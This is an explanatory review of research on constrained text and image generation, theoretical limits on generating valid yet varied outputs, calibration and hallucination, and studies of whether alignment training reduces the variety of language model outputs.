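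The main test compared SHIM with the masking tool Syncode and with ASAp, which learns from dead ends while it generates. It used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. The metric was KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Method | Mean divergence from target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (Syncode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
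| Online sampling (ASAp) | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, probably because it avoided openings that force a long ending.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages ASAp, which can need thousands of samples to converge but had only 100 per grammar. The divergence score also covers only valid strings that appeared in 1,000 unconstrained draws, so it would not reveal whether a method gives far too much probability to valid strings that the model rarely writes.

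In tests on SQL database queries, the logistic regression had lower divergence than masking on three of the four questions, but on the fourth its divergence was 0.375 and masking's was 0.251. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one query, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

### Revising a valid draft

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the bias without estimating future validity at all. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through many small random changes. Their program starts with a masked output w, keeps a randomly chosen opening part of it, and has the model rewrite the rest under the mask. It then replaces w with the new version w′ with probability

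min{1, [P(w′) × q(w | w′)] / [P(w) × q(w′ | w)]},

where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ when the current draft is w. The unknown total P(L) cancels out of the fraction. Every draft is valid, so the program can stop at any point, and more steps bring it closer to the target.

The simplest version rewrites the whole output at each step. In the seventeen-string example, masking proposes 00000 half the time and each other string 1/32 of the time, although the model assigns them all equal probability. The formula corrects for this by always accepting a move away from 00000 and accepting a move to it with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 7% after five, approaching 1/17, or 5.9%.

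On benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten steps of this version cut the divergence to about a fifth of that under masking, but each output required ten further generations.

### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, guess all the missing tokens at once, keep some of the guesses and repeat, rather than writing from left to right. Blocking tokens separately at each position doesn't work for them. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the two positions independently can produce "..".

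The method expresses the rule as a finite automaton. In each round, the program draws a complete valid text much as the improviser drew its strings, but adds up the probabilities of the valid endings instead of counting them. It then keeps some of the tokens and blanks out the rest, and the model predicts those tokens again. The final text always obeys the rule. Processing different parts of the text in parallel cut the extra running time from 114% to 4%.

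With a deterministic automaton, the draw in each round is exact, but *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the series of rounds can still be biased. Its example is a three-letter string that must consist of any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last letter is already b. The model fills the middle position first, and it initially gives a and b equal odds in each open position.

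If the middle letter is a, the first must also be a, which the model initially gives a probability of 1/2. If the middle letter is b, either first letter is allowed. The method therefore picks a for the middle with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. But once that a is in place, the model updates its prediction and gives a 90% probability of a in the first position. The correct probability of a in the middle was therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 9/19, or about 47%.

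Thimmaiah and colleagues correct this by running several candidate texts side by side. They weight each one by the ratio of its new estimate to its old one, here 0.9/0.5, and let candidates with more weight replace those with less. The result is still approximate when there are only a few candidates.

### Keeping images and physical fields inside a constraint

Image generators and many models of physical systems also use diffusion, but on numbers. They start from random noise, and a network called a denoiser estimates the clean result at each step. In *Predict-Project-Renoise*, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) show that the exact correction again depends on future validity. Each step should push the sample in the direction that most quickly raises its chance of ending inside the constraint. They approximate this in three stages:

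1. Predict: take an ordinary denoising step.
2. Project: adjust the noisy sample until the denoiser's estimate of the clean result meets the constraint as closely as possible.
3. Renoise: add fresh noise to that estimate, at the level that suits this point in the process.

The program repeats the second and third stages several times before moving on. Adjusting the clean estimate directly would be simpler, but it can put a sudden break into a smooth wave. Without the fresh noise, repeated projection pulls samples towards the nearest permitted points, which can cause mode collapse.

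The main test generated waves that follow the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, and required them to match readings at three moments. The method met this constraint, within a stated tolerance, in 82.7% of samples, compared with 8.2% for the best of seven other methods. About one sample in six still failed, so anyone who needs a hard constraint would have to check the samples and discard the failures.

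That test is a weak measure of variety, because the readings came from one known wave and the right answers were nearly identical. A simpler test with points on a plane measured how well the samples covered the permitted region. A score of 0.5 would mean a perfect match with the target distribution, and the method scored 0.375. One rival had the same score but met the constraint in only 30.3% of samples, compared with 79.0% for the method.

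The method also needs a constraint whose violation a program can measure on a smooth scale. Many checkers only pass or fail a finished image. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn from such pass-or-fail labels to predict whether a finished sample will be valid. The strength of the correction has to vary from sample to sample. Making it equal for all samples at each noise level reduced the share that met the constraint by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

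Some physical rules are easier to impose. *Structural Constraint Integration in Generative Model for Discovery of Quantum Material Candidates* (2024) introduced SCIGEN, which designs crystals whose atoms must form a given pattern, such as a honeycomb. SCIGEN restores the pattern after every denoising step and lets the model fill in the other atoms. The researchers then screen the results for electrical neutrality and likely stability, because a crystal can have the right pattern and still be impossible to make.

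### What a written rule leaves out

Enforcement ensures that the output follows the rule as written. How much this improves the output depends on how much of the task the rule captures, as Dang and Ermon's results for the model Dream-7B show. Those results come from greedy decoding, in which the model takes its most probable guesses instead of drawing at random.

| Task | What the rule requires | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule |
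|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | Correct sums that end at the target | 53.6% | 100% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | The grid format and the given digits | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Database queries | SQL grammar and existing table and column names | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Maths word problems | Formulas only between set markers | 39.9% | 40.2% |

In the arithmetic task, any output that follows the rule is correct. The Sudoku rule doesn't check rows, columns or boxes, but the model could solve most of the puzzles once it followed the format. For database queries, 27.8% of the unconstrained outputs broke the rule. Making every query valid raised the share of correct ones by only 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the repaired queries were still wrong.

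A more faithful method does not always give more variety. It does in the seventeen-string example, but Alpay and Senturk describe a case where it gives less. Only two outputs are valid, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, and its chance of then finishing validly is 10% after "a" and 1% after "b". Masking produces "a" 60% of the time and "ba" 40% of the time, while the target distribution is about 94% "a" and 6% "ba". The exact correction makes this system more repetitive because it restores the model's own probabilities.

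Variety can also be more useful than faithfulness. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their SQLite scripts as starting points for fuzz testing, which tries to reach as many branches of a program's code as possible. After an hour, scripts from their best sampler had reached 33.70% of the branches, compared with 28.26% for masked scripts. The version of their sampler that came closest to the model's distribution did not reach the most code, though the differences between versions were small and the team tested only one model on two programs. In the lighthouse example, though, if the model sets nine out of ten valid stories in a storm, a perfectly faithful sampler will do the same.

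## Does avoiding every invalid output force a system to give up variety?

Nobody has a written rule for which stories suit an eight-year-old, but a parent could easily provide examples. A system that learns from these examples has to infer the acceptance set, and many different sets fit the same examples. If it assumes too large a set, some of its stories will frighten the child, but if it assumes too small a set, its stories will be safe but alike. Computer scientists have studied this choice in a simplified setting, where outputs are strings of symbols and each string is either valid or invalid.

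### Learning from valid examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) models the problem as a game. A language here is any set of strings, so it can stand for an acceptance set. From an infinite list of candidate languages, each containing infinitely many strings, an adversary secretly picks a target, K. It reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the generator outputs a string and gets no feedback on whether it was valid. The generator succeeds if, from some step on, every output belongs to K and is not among the examples so far.

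Suppose the multiples of each positive integer k form one candidate language. The adversary reveals 12 and 30. The target could then be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, since only those numbers divide both examples. Multiples of 6 belong to all four candidates, so 18 is a safe output whichever is the target. But if the target is all the positive integers, the safe outputs make up only a sixth of it.

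In this family the restriction is temporary, because k is itself a multiple of k and the adversary must eventually reveal it. From then on, k is the largest number that divides every example, and the safe outputs are all the remaining members of the target. The generator cannot detect when this has happened. If the next example is 6, the target may be the multiples of 6 or the multiples of 3.

### Why generating is easier than identifying

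In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner names the target language instead of producing new members of it. Its answers must be right from some step on. For the multiples of k, it can achieve this by naming the largest number that divides all the examples so far.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses a family of languages in which no learner can identify every member. The family contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "0 upwards", which the learner must eventually do because that may be the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "−1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target was the set of all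 integers, and the learner named the wrong language infinitely often.

Generating from the same family is easy. Any integer above the largest example belongs to every candidate that is still possible, so the generator never needs to identify the target.

Some families have no such safe choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which each language is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus any finite set of stray numbers. All the examples so far could be strays, so no further number is certain to be valid. The generator can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest examples to the larger one. Because there are only finitely many strays, the two largest examples eventually both come from the sequence, and every output from then on is valid. The generator may make errors before that point, and it cannot confirm that they have stopped.

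To handle every family at once, one might go down the list of candidates and generate from the first that contains all the examples. This fails when a language larger than K comes before K on the list. If "all positive integers" comes before "multiples of 6", no multiple of 6 will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan fix this by preferring smaller languages. At step t their algorithm does the following:

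1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Of those that remain, keep each one that lies inside every earlier one that remains. The languages it keeps form a nested chain.
3. Output a new string from the last and smallest language in the chain.

This works because any candidate earlier than K that does not contain all of K drops out once the adversary reveals a string in K that it lacks. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so after some step all the earlier survivors contain K, and K stays in the chain from then on. Once t is also large enough to reach K on the list, the smallest language in the chain is K or a subset of K, so every later output is valid.

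The argument works for every countable family, meaning any family whose members can be put in a list. This includes the family of all sets that computer programs can define. But the algorithm can never determine which language in the chain is K, so it must keep moving to smaller ones to avoid invalid outputs. For some families, its outputs eventually cover a vanishing share of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse and left open whether every generator that eventually produces only valid outputs must lose variety in this way.

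### When full coverage is impossible

The first answers were discouraging. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, considered all the strings that a generator could output after training on a finite number of examples. They required this set to match the unseen part of K, with nothing missing and nothing invalid. They also drew the examples at random from K instead of letting an adversary choose them. They proved that if no learner can identify the languages in a family, no generator can reliably achieve this match, however many examples it receives. The proof assumes that a program can determine whether the generator could ever output a given string, as it can for any system that writes one token at a time, including language models.

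Random sampling makes validity easier to reach, but it does not provide full coverage. For any one distribution of examples, the probability that a suitable generator can still make an error falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently constructed a family for which no generator can achieve full coverage, even under a slightly weaker definition. Kalavasis and colleagues then removed the assumption from their own theorem. Such a proof can work as follows for the integers. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's possible outputs are exactly the unrevealed integers from 0 upwards. It then reveals −1, waits for the generator to adjust to the integers from −1 upwards, and continues in the same way with lower numbers. If the generator ever fails to adjust, it fails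 on the target for that stage. If it always adjusts, the target is all the integers, and the generator fails because infinitely often its possible outputs excluded everything below some number.

Full coverage is possible exactly when the family meets a condition that Dana Angluin found in 1980 while studying identification. Every language in the family must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that no proper subset of that language in the family contains. For the multiples of k, the single number k is a tell-tale, which makes that family easier than the general case. In the other family, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member, and the language that starts there contains every integer in the finite set.

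Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings helps only a little. It makes coverage possible for the family containing the set of all positive integers and every set formed by removing one integer from it. Coverage is still impossible for the regular languages, which are the sets that finite automata can recognise.

### What negative examples change

The simple method of using the first candidate on the list that fits the examples can fail when the system sees only valid strings, but it works when the system also sees strings labelled as invalid. If "all positive integers" comes before "multiples of 6", a label marking 7 as invalid rules out "all positive integers". Every wrong candidate differs from K on some string, so the label for that string will eventually eliminate it, and the method settles on K. Kalavasis and colleagues use this old result of Gold's to show that full coverage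 is possible for every countable family when both valid and invalid examples are available. They take it as support for giving language models human feedback after their initial training.

The labels have to concern the target itself. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator of mathematics that has a perfect proof checker but must infer from examples which correct statements are valuable. The checker supplies negative examples only of incorrect statements, so among candidates that share the same set of correct statements, it does not help make full coverage of the valuable ones possible. A word counter has the same limitation for stories, since it can reject a 560-word story for its length but can't detect that a 400-word story is frightening.

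### Covering half of the target

Full coverage is a severe demand. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked instead what share of the target a generator can cover while still becoming valid. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and let O be the set of all the strings in K that the generator ever outputs. The lower density of O in K is

lim inf |O ∩ {first n strings of K}| / n, as n grows without limit.

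If this density equals 0.3, then for any figure below 0.3, the generator's share of the first n strings does not stay below that figure as n grows. For example, the multiples of 6 have density 1/6 in the positive integers.

No generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the target from the start. The adversary can always reveal the earliest string in the order that neither side has produced, so it reaches at least half of the first n strings before the generator does. The limit is 1/2 because the two sides take turns. If the generator produced nine outputs for each example, the same argument would give a limit of 9/10.

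Kleinberg and Wei first found a generator that, for every countable family, eventually produces only valid output and always reaches a density of at least 1/8. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible. The paper also dropped the assumption that every string in K eventually appears as an example. If the examples have density α in K, the generator can guarantee a density of α/2, so examples with a density of 40% guarantee output with a density of at least 20%.

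The integers illustrate how a generator can be both broad and eventually valid. A generator that never goes below the smallest example makes no errors, but if the adversary reveals 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, it never outputs a negative number. Suppose instead that whenever a new smallest example arrives, the generator outputs the number just below it. If the target has a smallest member, this can happen only finitely often, so the generator makes finitely many errors. If the target is all integers, the generator outputs every negative number in that sequence before the adversary reveals it. A cleverer adversary could do better against this rule, and the general algorithms are much more elaborate, but they also make guesses that would be wrong only finitely often.

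These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems because they define breadth differently. The impossibility theorems consider what a generator could still output if the examples stopped, and their definition of breadth lets it miss only finitely many strings. Density counts everything the generator outputs over an endless run, as new examples keep arriving, and allows infinitely many omissions. For example, a generator of integers might at every moment be able to output only numbers above some limit, yet still cover a good share of all integers as that limit falls.

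The difference matters once training stops. Kleinberg and Wei studied generators that choose a candidate language at each step and draw their output from it. For some families, every such generator that becomes valid must keep returning to candidates that cover almost none of the target. If training stopped at one of those steps, the generator would have a very narrow range, even if its coverage over the whole run would have been 1/2.

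### Gaps that an average hides

A generator can also have a high density and still miss whole kinds of output. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives a numerical example. Removing the integers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for every k from the positive integers leaves a set with density 1, although the gaps grow without limit. If the outputs were stories, a gap like this might contain all the funny ones.

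To detect such gaps, they treat strings as points in a space where similar strings lie close together, much as language models represent text. Local density is the share of the target that the generator covers in the large region it covers least. The guarantee of 1/2 fails under this measure, because for some countable families every generator that becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

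Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, later worked out how much local coverage is possible. When the strings lie along a line, each target has its own best local density between 0 and 1/2, and one generator can achieve the best density for every target in the family. In two or more dimensions, there may be no single generator that does this. They construct a family in which one generator guarantees a local density of 1/4 for a target K₀, and another guarantees 1/2 for every other target. But if a single generator guarantees x for K₀ and y for all the others, then x + y ≤ 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/2 for the others therefore guarantees nothing for K₀, and one that guarantees 1/4 for K₀ can guarantee at most 1/4 for the others.

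The conflict arises because regions can be long and thin. Roughly, the generator gets one useful output from each square of four neighbouring points. One choice helps cover horizontal regions and another helps cover vertical ones, but the generator has to choose before the examples show which kind matters. No design removes this conflict, so the designer has to decide which targets to prioritize.

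### What a few errors can buy

All these generators must eventually stop making errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) shows that relaxing this requirement slightly can greatly increase coverage. In the paper, each string has a deadline and counts only if the generator outputs it in time. For some families of languages, any generator that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero, however generous the deadlines are. This happens because the adversary can reveal strings from a very thin language for so long that a generator that avoids errors has to stay inside it and misses the deadlines for the rest of the target.

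If the generator may instead keep making errors forever, as long as their share of its output shrinks towards zero, it can use a few outputs for strings outside the thin language. With suitable deadlines, this restores the full density of 1/2. For example, if the i-th string is due by step i², the permitted error rate at step t must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. If it shrinks faster, timely coverage can again fall to zero. Deadlines that grow only in proportion to i are too strict even for a generator with a vanishing error rate.

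Li and colleagues found a similar jump without deadlines. In the families they constructed, existing literature contains a share α of the valuable statements. A generator that outputs only finitely many worthless statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may output infinitely many worthless statements, even at a rate that falls to zero, the limit rises to 1 − α/2. If α is 40%, the limit rises from 20% to 80%.

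Allowing rare errors does not always help in this way. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) point out in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, for countable families without deadlines, a generator can already reach 1/2 with finitely many errors when every string in the target eventually appears. But they prove that for some families too large to put in a list, no generator can stop making errors, though one can make them so rarely that their rate falls to zero.

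### How far the theorems apply to real models

An impossibility theorem of this kind means that every generator fails on at least one target in a family. It does not establish that the acceptance set for children's stories is such a target. The theorem also assumes that an adversary orders the examples to make the generator fail, whereas nobody chooses a model's training text for that purpose. Real models also hallucinate for other reasons, including some that come from how companies train them. The positive theorems are no closer to practice, because they assume that every example is valid and that the target is on the list of candidates, and they place no limit on the generator's computation. They also count near-identical strings as different, as the theory of improvisers does.

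The guarantee is furthest from practice because it applies only "eventually". With the original algorithm, an awkward order of examples can delay validity for an arbitrarily long time. Charikar and Pabbaraju found another algorithm that produces only valid output after seeing a fixed number of different examples, whatever their order. But that number depends on the unknown target, and the algorithm needs more information about the candidates than whether each one contains a given string.

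Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that the number of examples needed can be very large even when the list of candidates is finite. Suppose two candidates share exactly a million strings. The adversary can reveal all million, and any new string will then be invalid for at least one candidate, so a million examples are not enough to guarantee a valid output. For candidates that finite automata can recognise, the number needed can grow doubly exponentially with the number of candidates. In one construction, 2¹⁶ examples (65,536) are too few for four candidates, and 2²⁵⁶ are too few for eight. For two context-free languages, no program can calculate in every case how many examples would be enough.

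A long run of valid outputs therefore doesn't prove that a generator has stopped making errors. A parent who wants a suitable story tonight needs a guarantee that holds after a known number of examples, which in practice requires assumptions about how those examples were chosen.

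## Does training for accuracy and good behaviour make a model less inventive?

The theorems on breadth describe what any generator might have to give up in the worst case. In practice, developers train models to state fewer falsehoods and follow instructions well, and this training might also remove some of the invention that people wanted. The loss would be hard to avoid if novelty and error had the same cause, as they do in one kind of image generator.

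### New pictures from an imperfect fit

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing noise added to its training pictures. At each step of making a new picture, it estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy picture should change to become more probable. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) starts from the fact that a model that learned the score perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures.

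The perfect score for a noisy picture x is

score(x) = Σ W(i | x) × (a·yᵢ − x) / (1 − a²),

where yᵢ is training picture i, a is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk it, and W(i | x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of yᵢ. Every training picture therefore pulls on x, and the likelier ones pull harder. If x lies slightly closer to one training picture than to the others, that picture's pull brings it closer still, which raises the picture's weight again. By the last step one training picture has nearly all the weight, and x has become a copy of it.

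Real models avoid this because their networks cannot compute the perfect score. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which calculate the change to each pixel from a small patch around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. They derived the best score available under these two restrictions. It has the same form as the perfect score but compares patches instead of whole pictures. Different parts of a generated picture can therefore match patches from different training pictures, producing a mosaic that matches no training picture as a whole.

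Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner can produce only those two. A model restricted to three-by-three patches can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. A picture with a lone black pixel on a white background fails, because the other eight pixels in the black pixel's patch are white. A picture of vertical stripes two pixels wide passes, because the patch around any pixel has two columns of that pixel's colour and one of the other. The number of pictures that pass grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

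Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by matching their formula's patch size at each step to trained networks, then giving the formula and the networks the same starting noise. On four collections of small images, the median r² between the two outputs ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The same restriction produces errors. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture turns into a trouser leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere. Networks trained on pictures of clothing produced tops with three arms and trousers with three legs, which look normal in each small patch. The formula produced the same faults from the same noise.

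Removing such errors need not remove the novelty. Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with one such network on 100 images and found a median r² of 0.77. The formula for a perfect learner scored only 0.48, which suggests that the network was not just copying. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to turn the patch mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background, though nobody yet has a formula for how attention does this.

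Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to models whose outputs consist of symbols from a fixed list, as text does. When the noise replaces symbols with random ones, the best local prediction is a vote among all the training patches. A patch that disagrees with the noisy one in d places has a weight of e^(−βd), with

β = log(1 + αK / (1 − α)),

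where K is the number of possible symbols and α is the probability that the noise has left a symbol alone. With two symbols and α = 0.5, each disagreement divides a patch's weight by 3. At α = 0.9 it divides the weight by 19, so the closest patches dominate as the noise disappears.

On small photographs reduced to eight colour values, trained networks and the formula gave the same most likely value 92% of the time with three-by-three patches. Agreement fell to 82% with seven-by-seven patches, which have far more possible patterns than the training pictures can cover.

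The exact formula fails for masked diffusion, the method behind language models that fill in blanks. It copies from training patches that match every visible symbol, and it gives no prediction when no patch matches, whereas trained networks still make one. Bechara and colleagues could approximate the networks' predictions only by fitting β to each network. They tested small pictures and networks with a restricted view, so the theory may not apply to language models with attention.

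### Why a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong

Novelty and error are linked in another way in language models that write from left to right. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text about that often on average. According to Kalai's *When calibration goes awry*, the usual pre-training objective, predicting large amounts of text, naturally encourages calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

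Suppose a model learns from 10,000 true sentences about which keeper served at which lighthouse in which year, and 2,000 of them state a fact that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses that 20% share to estimate how often the next sentence would state a fact not seen at all. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training text. The model can't tell from the names and dates which of these statements are true, and the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

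Let U be the set of statements missing from the training text, and p(U) the probability that real text states one of them. As *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is p(U), up to an error term of order Kn/|U|, where K limits the number of true statements and n is the number of training sentences. The result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows these probabilities to differ by a fixed factor. When n is large compared with |U|/K, the bound no longer implies any hallucination.

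These conditions exclude much of what people want from a creative system. The argument covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. A model that has learned arithmetic can get a sum right without having seen it. Similarly, a model can learn from other stories what makes a story suitable for an eight-year-old, so the theorem doesn't imply that some fixed share of new stories must be unsuitable. The theorem doesn't explain every factual error either. Kalai notes that the Good–Turing estimate is small for references to academic papers, which models are notorious for inventing.

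A model can avoid the falsehoods by giving up calibration. It could repeat only facts from its training text, and so never state a new one, or it could admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training and testing discourage models from admitting ignorance because they reward guessing. In a talk with the same title, Vempala (2025) proposed giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting points for an error. If an error loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Guessing then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if p is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% when c = 3. If errors lose no points, any guess with a chance of being right raises the average score.

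A model trained this way would make fewer claims about real lighthouse keepers. The scoring rule would not stop it from inventing a keeper for a story, provided it could tell requests for fiction from requests for facts. Experiments would have to show whether methods that reduce hallucination leave invention intact in practice.

### Three ways to reduce hallucination

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected such methods to suppress creativity in general. They tested three:

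- Chain of Verification (CoVe): the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them and revises.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa): at each token, the software subtracts the prediction of an early layer of the network from that of a late one.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The team measured divergent creativity, the production of different ideas, in two ways. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions and a growing list of restrictions. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a model's program that none of the human solutions used. CS4 has 50 story requests, each with between 7 and 39 constraints, and its diversity score is based on the share of word sequences in a story that are not repeats. The figures below are relative changes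 from the same model without the method.

| Method | Programs (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | LLaMA 1B: up to +12.5%; LLaMA 8B and Qwen-coder 7B: +2% to +4%; Mistral 7B: −3% to +2% | LLaMA 1B and 8B: +5% to +8%; Mistral 7B: about +2% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5%, with one rise to +3% for Mistral 7B | LLaMA 1B: about −8%; LLaMA 8B and Mistral 7B: −3% to −2% |
| RAG | LLaMA 8B: down to −5%; LLaMA 70B: up to +3%; others within 3% either way | Not tested |

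Convergent creativity, the ability to solve a problem within its constraints, hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions keep a model from settling on its first idea, but they did not test this. RAG may have had little effect because it retrieved technical tutorials for problems written as short stories.

To study DoLa further, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer would be creative. Early layers predicted this better than late ones, and DoLa subtracts the output of early layers. When the researchers instead amplified the five layers most associated with creativity and suppressed the five least associated, scores for divergent thinking rose and scores for convergent thinking did not fall. The classifiers worked only on the model whose outputs they were trained on.

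These results weaken the idea that any gain in accuracy must make a model less inventive, but they are a limited test of it. Banerjee and colleagues did not report hallucination rates, so we don't know how much each method improved accuracy on these tasks. NeoCoder's divergent score also counts programs that don't work, and an incorrect program could easily contain a technique that no successful human used. The CS4 score measures wording, so a lighthouse story could score higher by using a larger vocabulary, even if it kept the familiar storm.

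### The same answer from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition on a much larger scale. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and put 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. The team then measured how similar the responses were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum similarity.

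For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, averaged 0.81. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 responses formed two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

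A user who consults several models may get less variety than expected. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, or training on text from other models, as possible reasons. They could not check because companies keep the details of training secret.

The repeated metaphors and mottos are better evidence of a problem than the average similarity scores, which need to be read with care. Responses paired at random across different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is only a guide to the scale. Two lighthouse stories will score well above that range because both are about lighthouses. The study also doesn't report how similar 50 human answers to the same request would be.

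### Where does the narrowing begin?

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses. Next, the model usually learns from pairs of responses, one ranked above the other, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the stages after pre-training, and they disagree about whether these stages cause the repetition.

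*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of variety in models' answers to alignment. Liu put 200 questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned one. All ten fell into a single group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one.

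The questions, however, come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the tuned model answered ten times that they pass through harmlessly. A user would want that consistency. Liu is concerned that many methods for detecting hallucination rely on disagreement among repeated answers, so they fail when a model gives the same false answer every time. The experiment was not designed to measure a loss of invention.

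The size of the effect also depends on how one measures it. Liu limited the answers to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, the tuned model's answers formed an average of 3.02 groups at that limit and 8.30 at 200 tokens, partly because longer texts overlap less in their characters. Grouping answers by meaning instead of by characters produced fewer groups. Over all 790 questions in the test, the share with only one group rose from 40% to 79%.

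It depends on the developer's training recipe too. For two other model families Liu could measure the intermediate stage:

| Model family | Base | After instruction tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | Not available | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned as Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned as Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Zephyr lost about as much variety in instruction tuning as in DPO. For Tulu 3, the difference between the base and the final model was small enough to be due to chance.

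### Habits from pre-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the repetition to pre-training in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They gave two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* at each stage of alignment. After instruction tuning, the responses to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform responses at each stage.

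This comparison has no figure for the base models, which don't reliably answer requests, so instruction tuning could still have been the cause. To test this, Fortier and colleagues trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five topics they planned to test. On most of these topics, the model still favoured one image over others.

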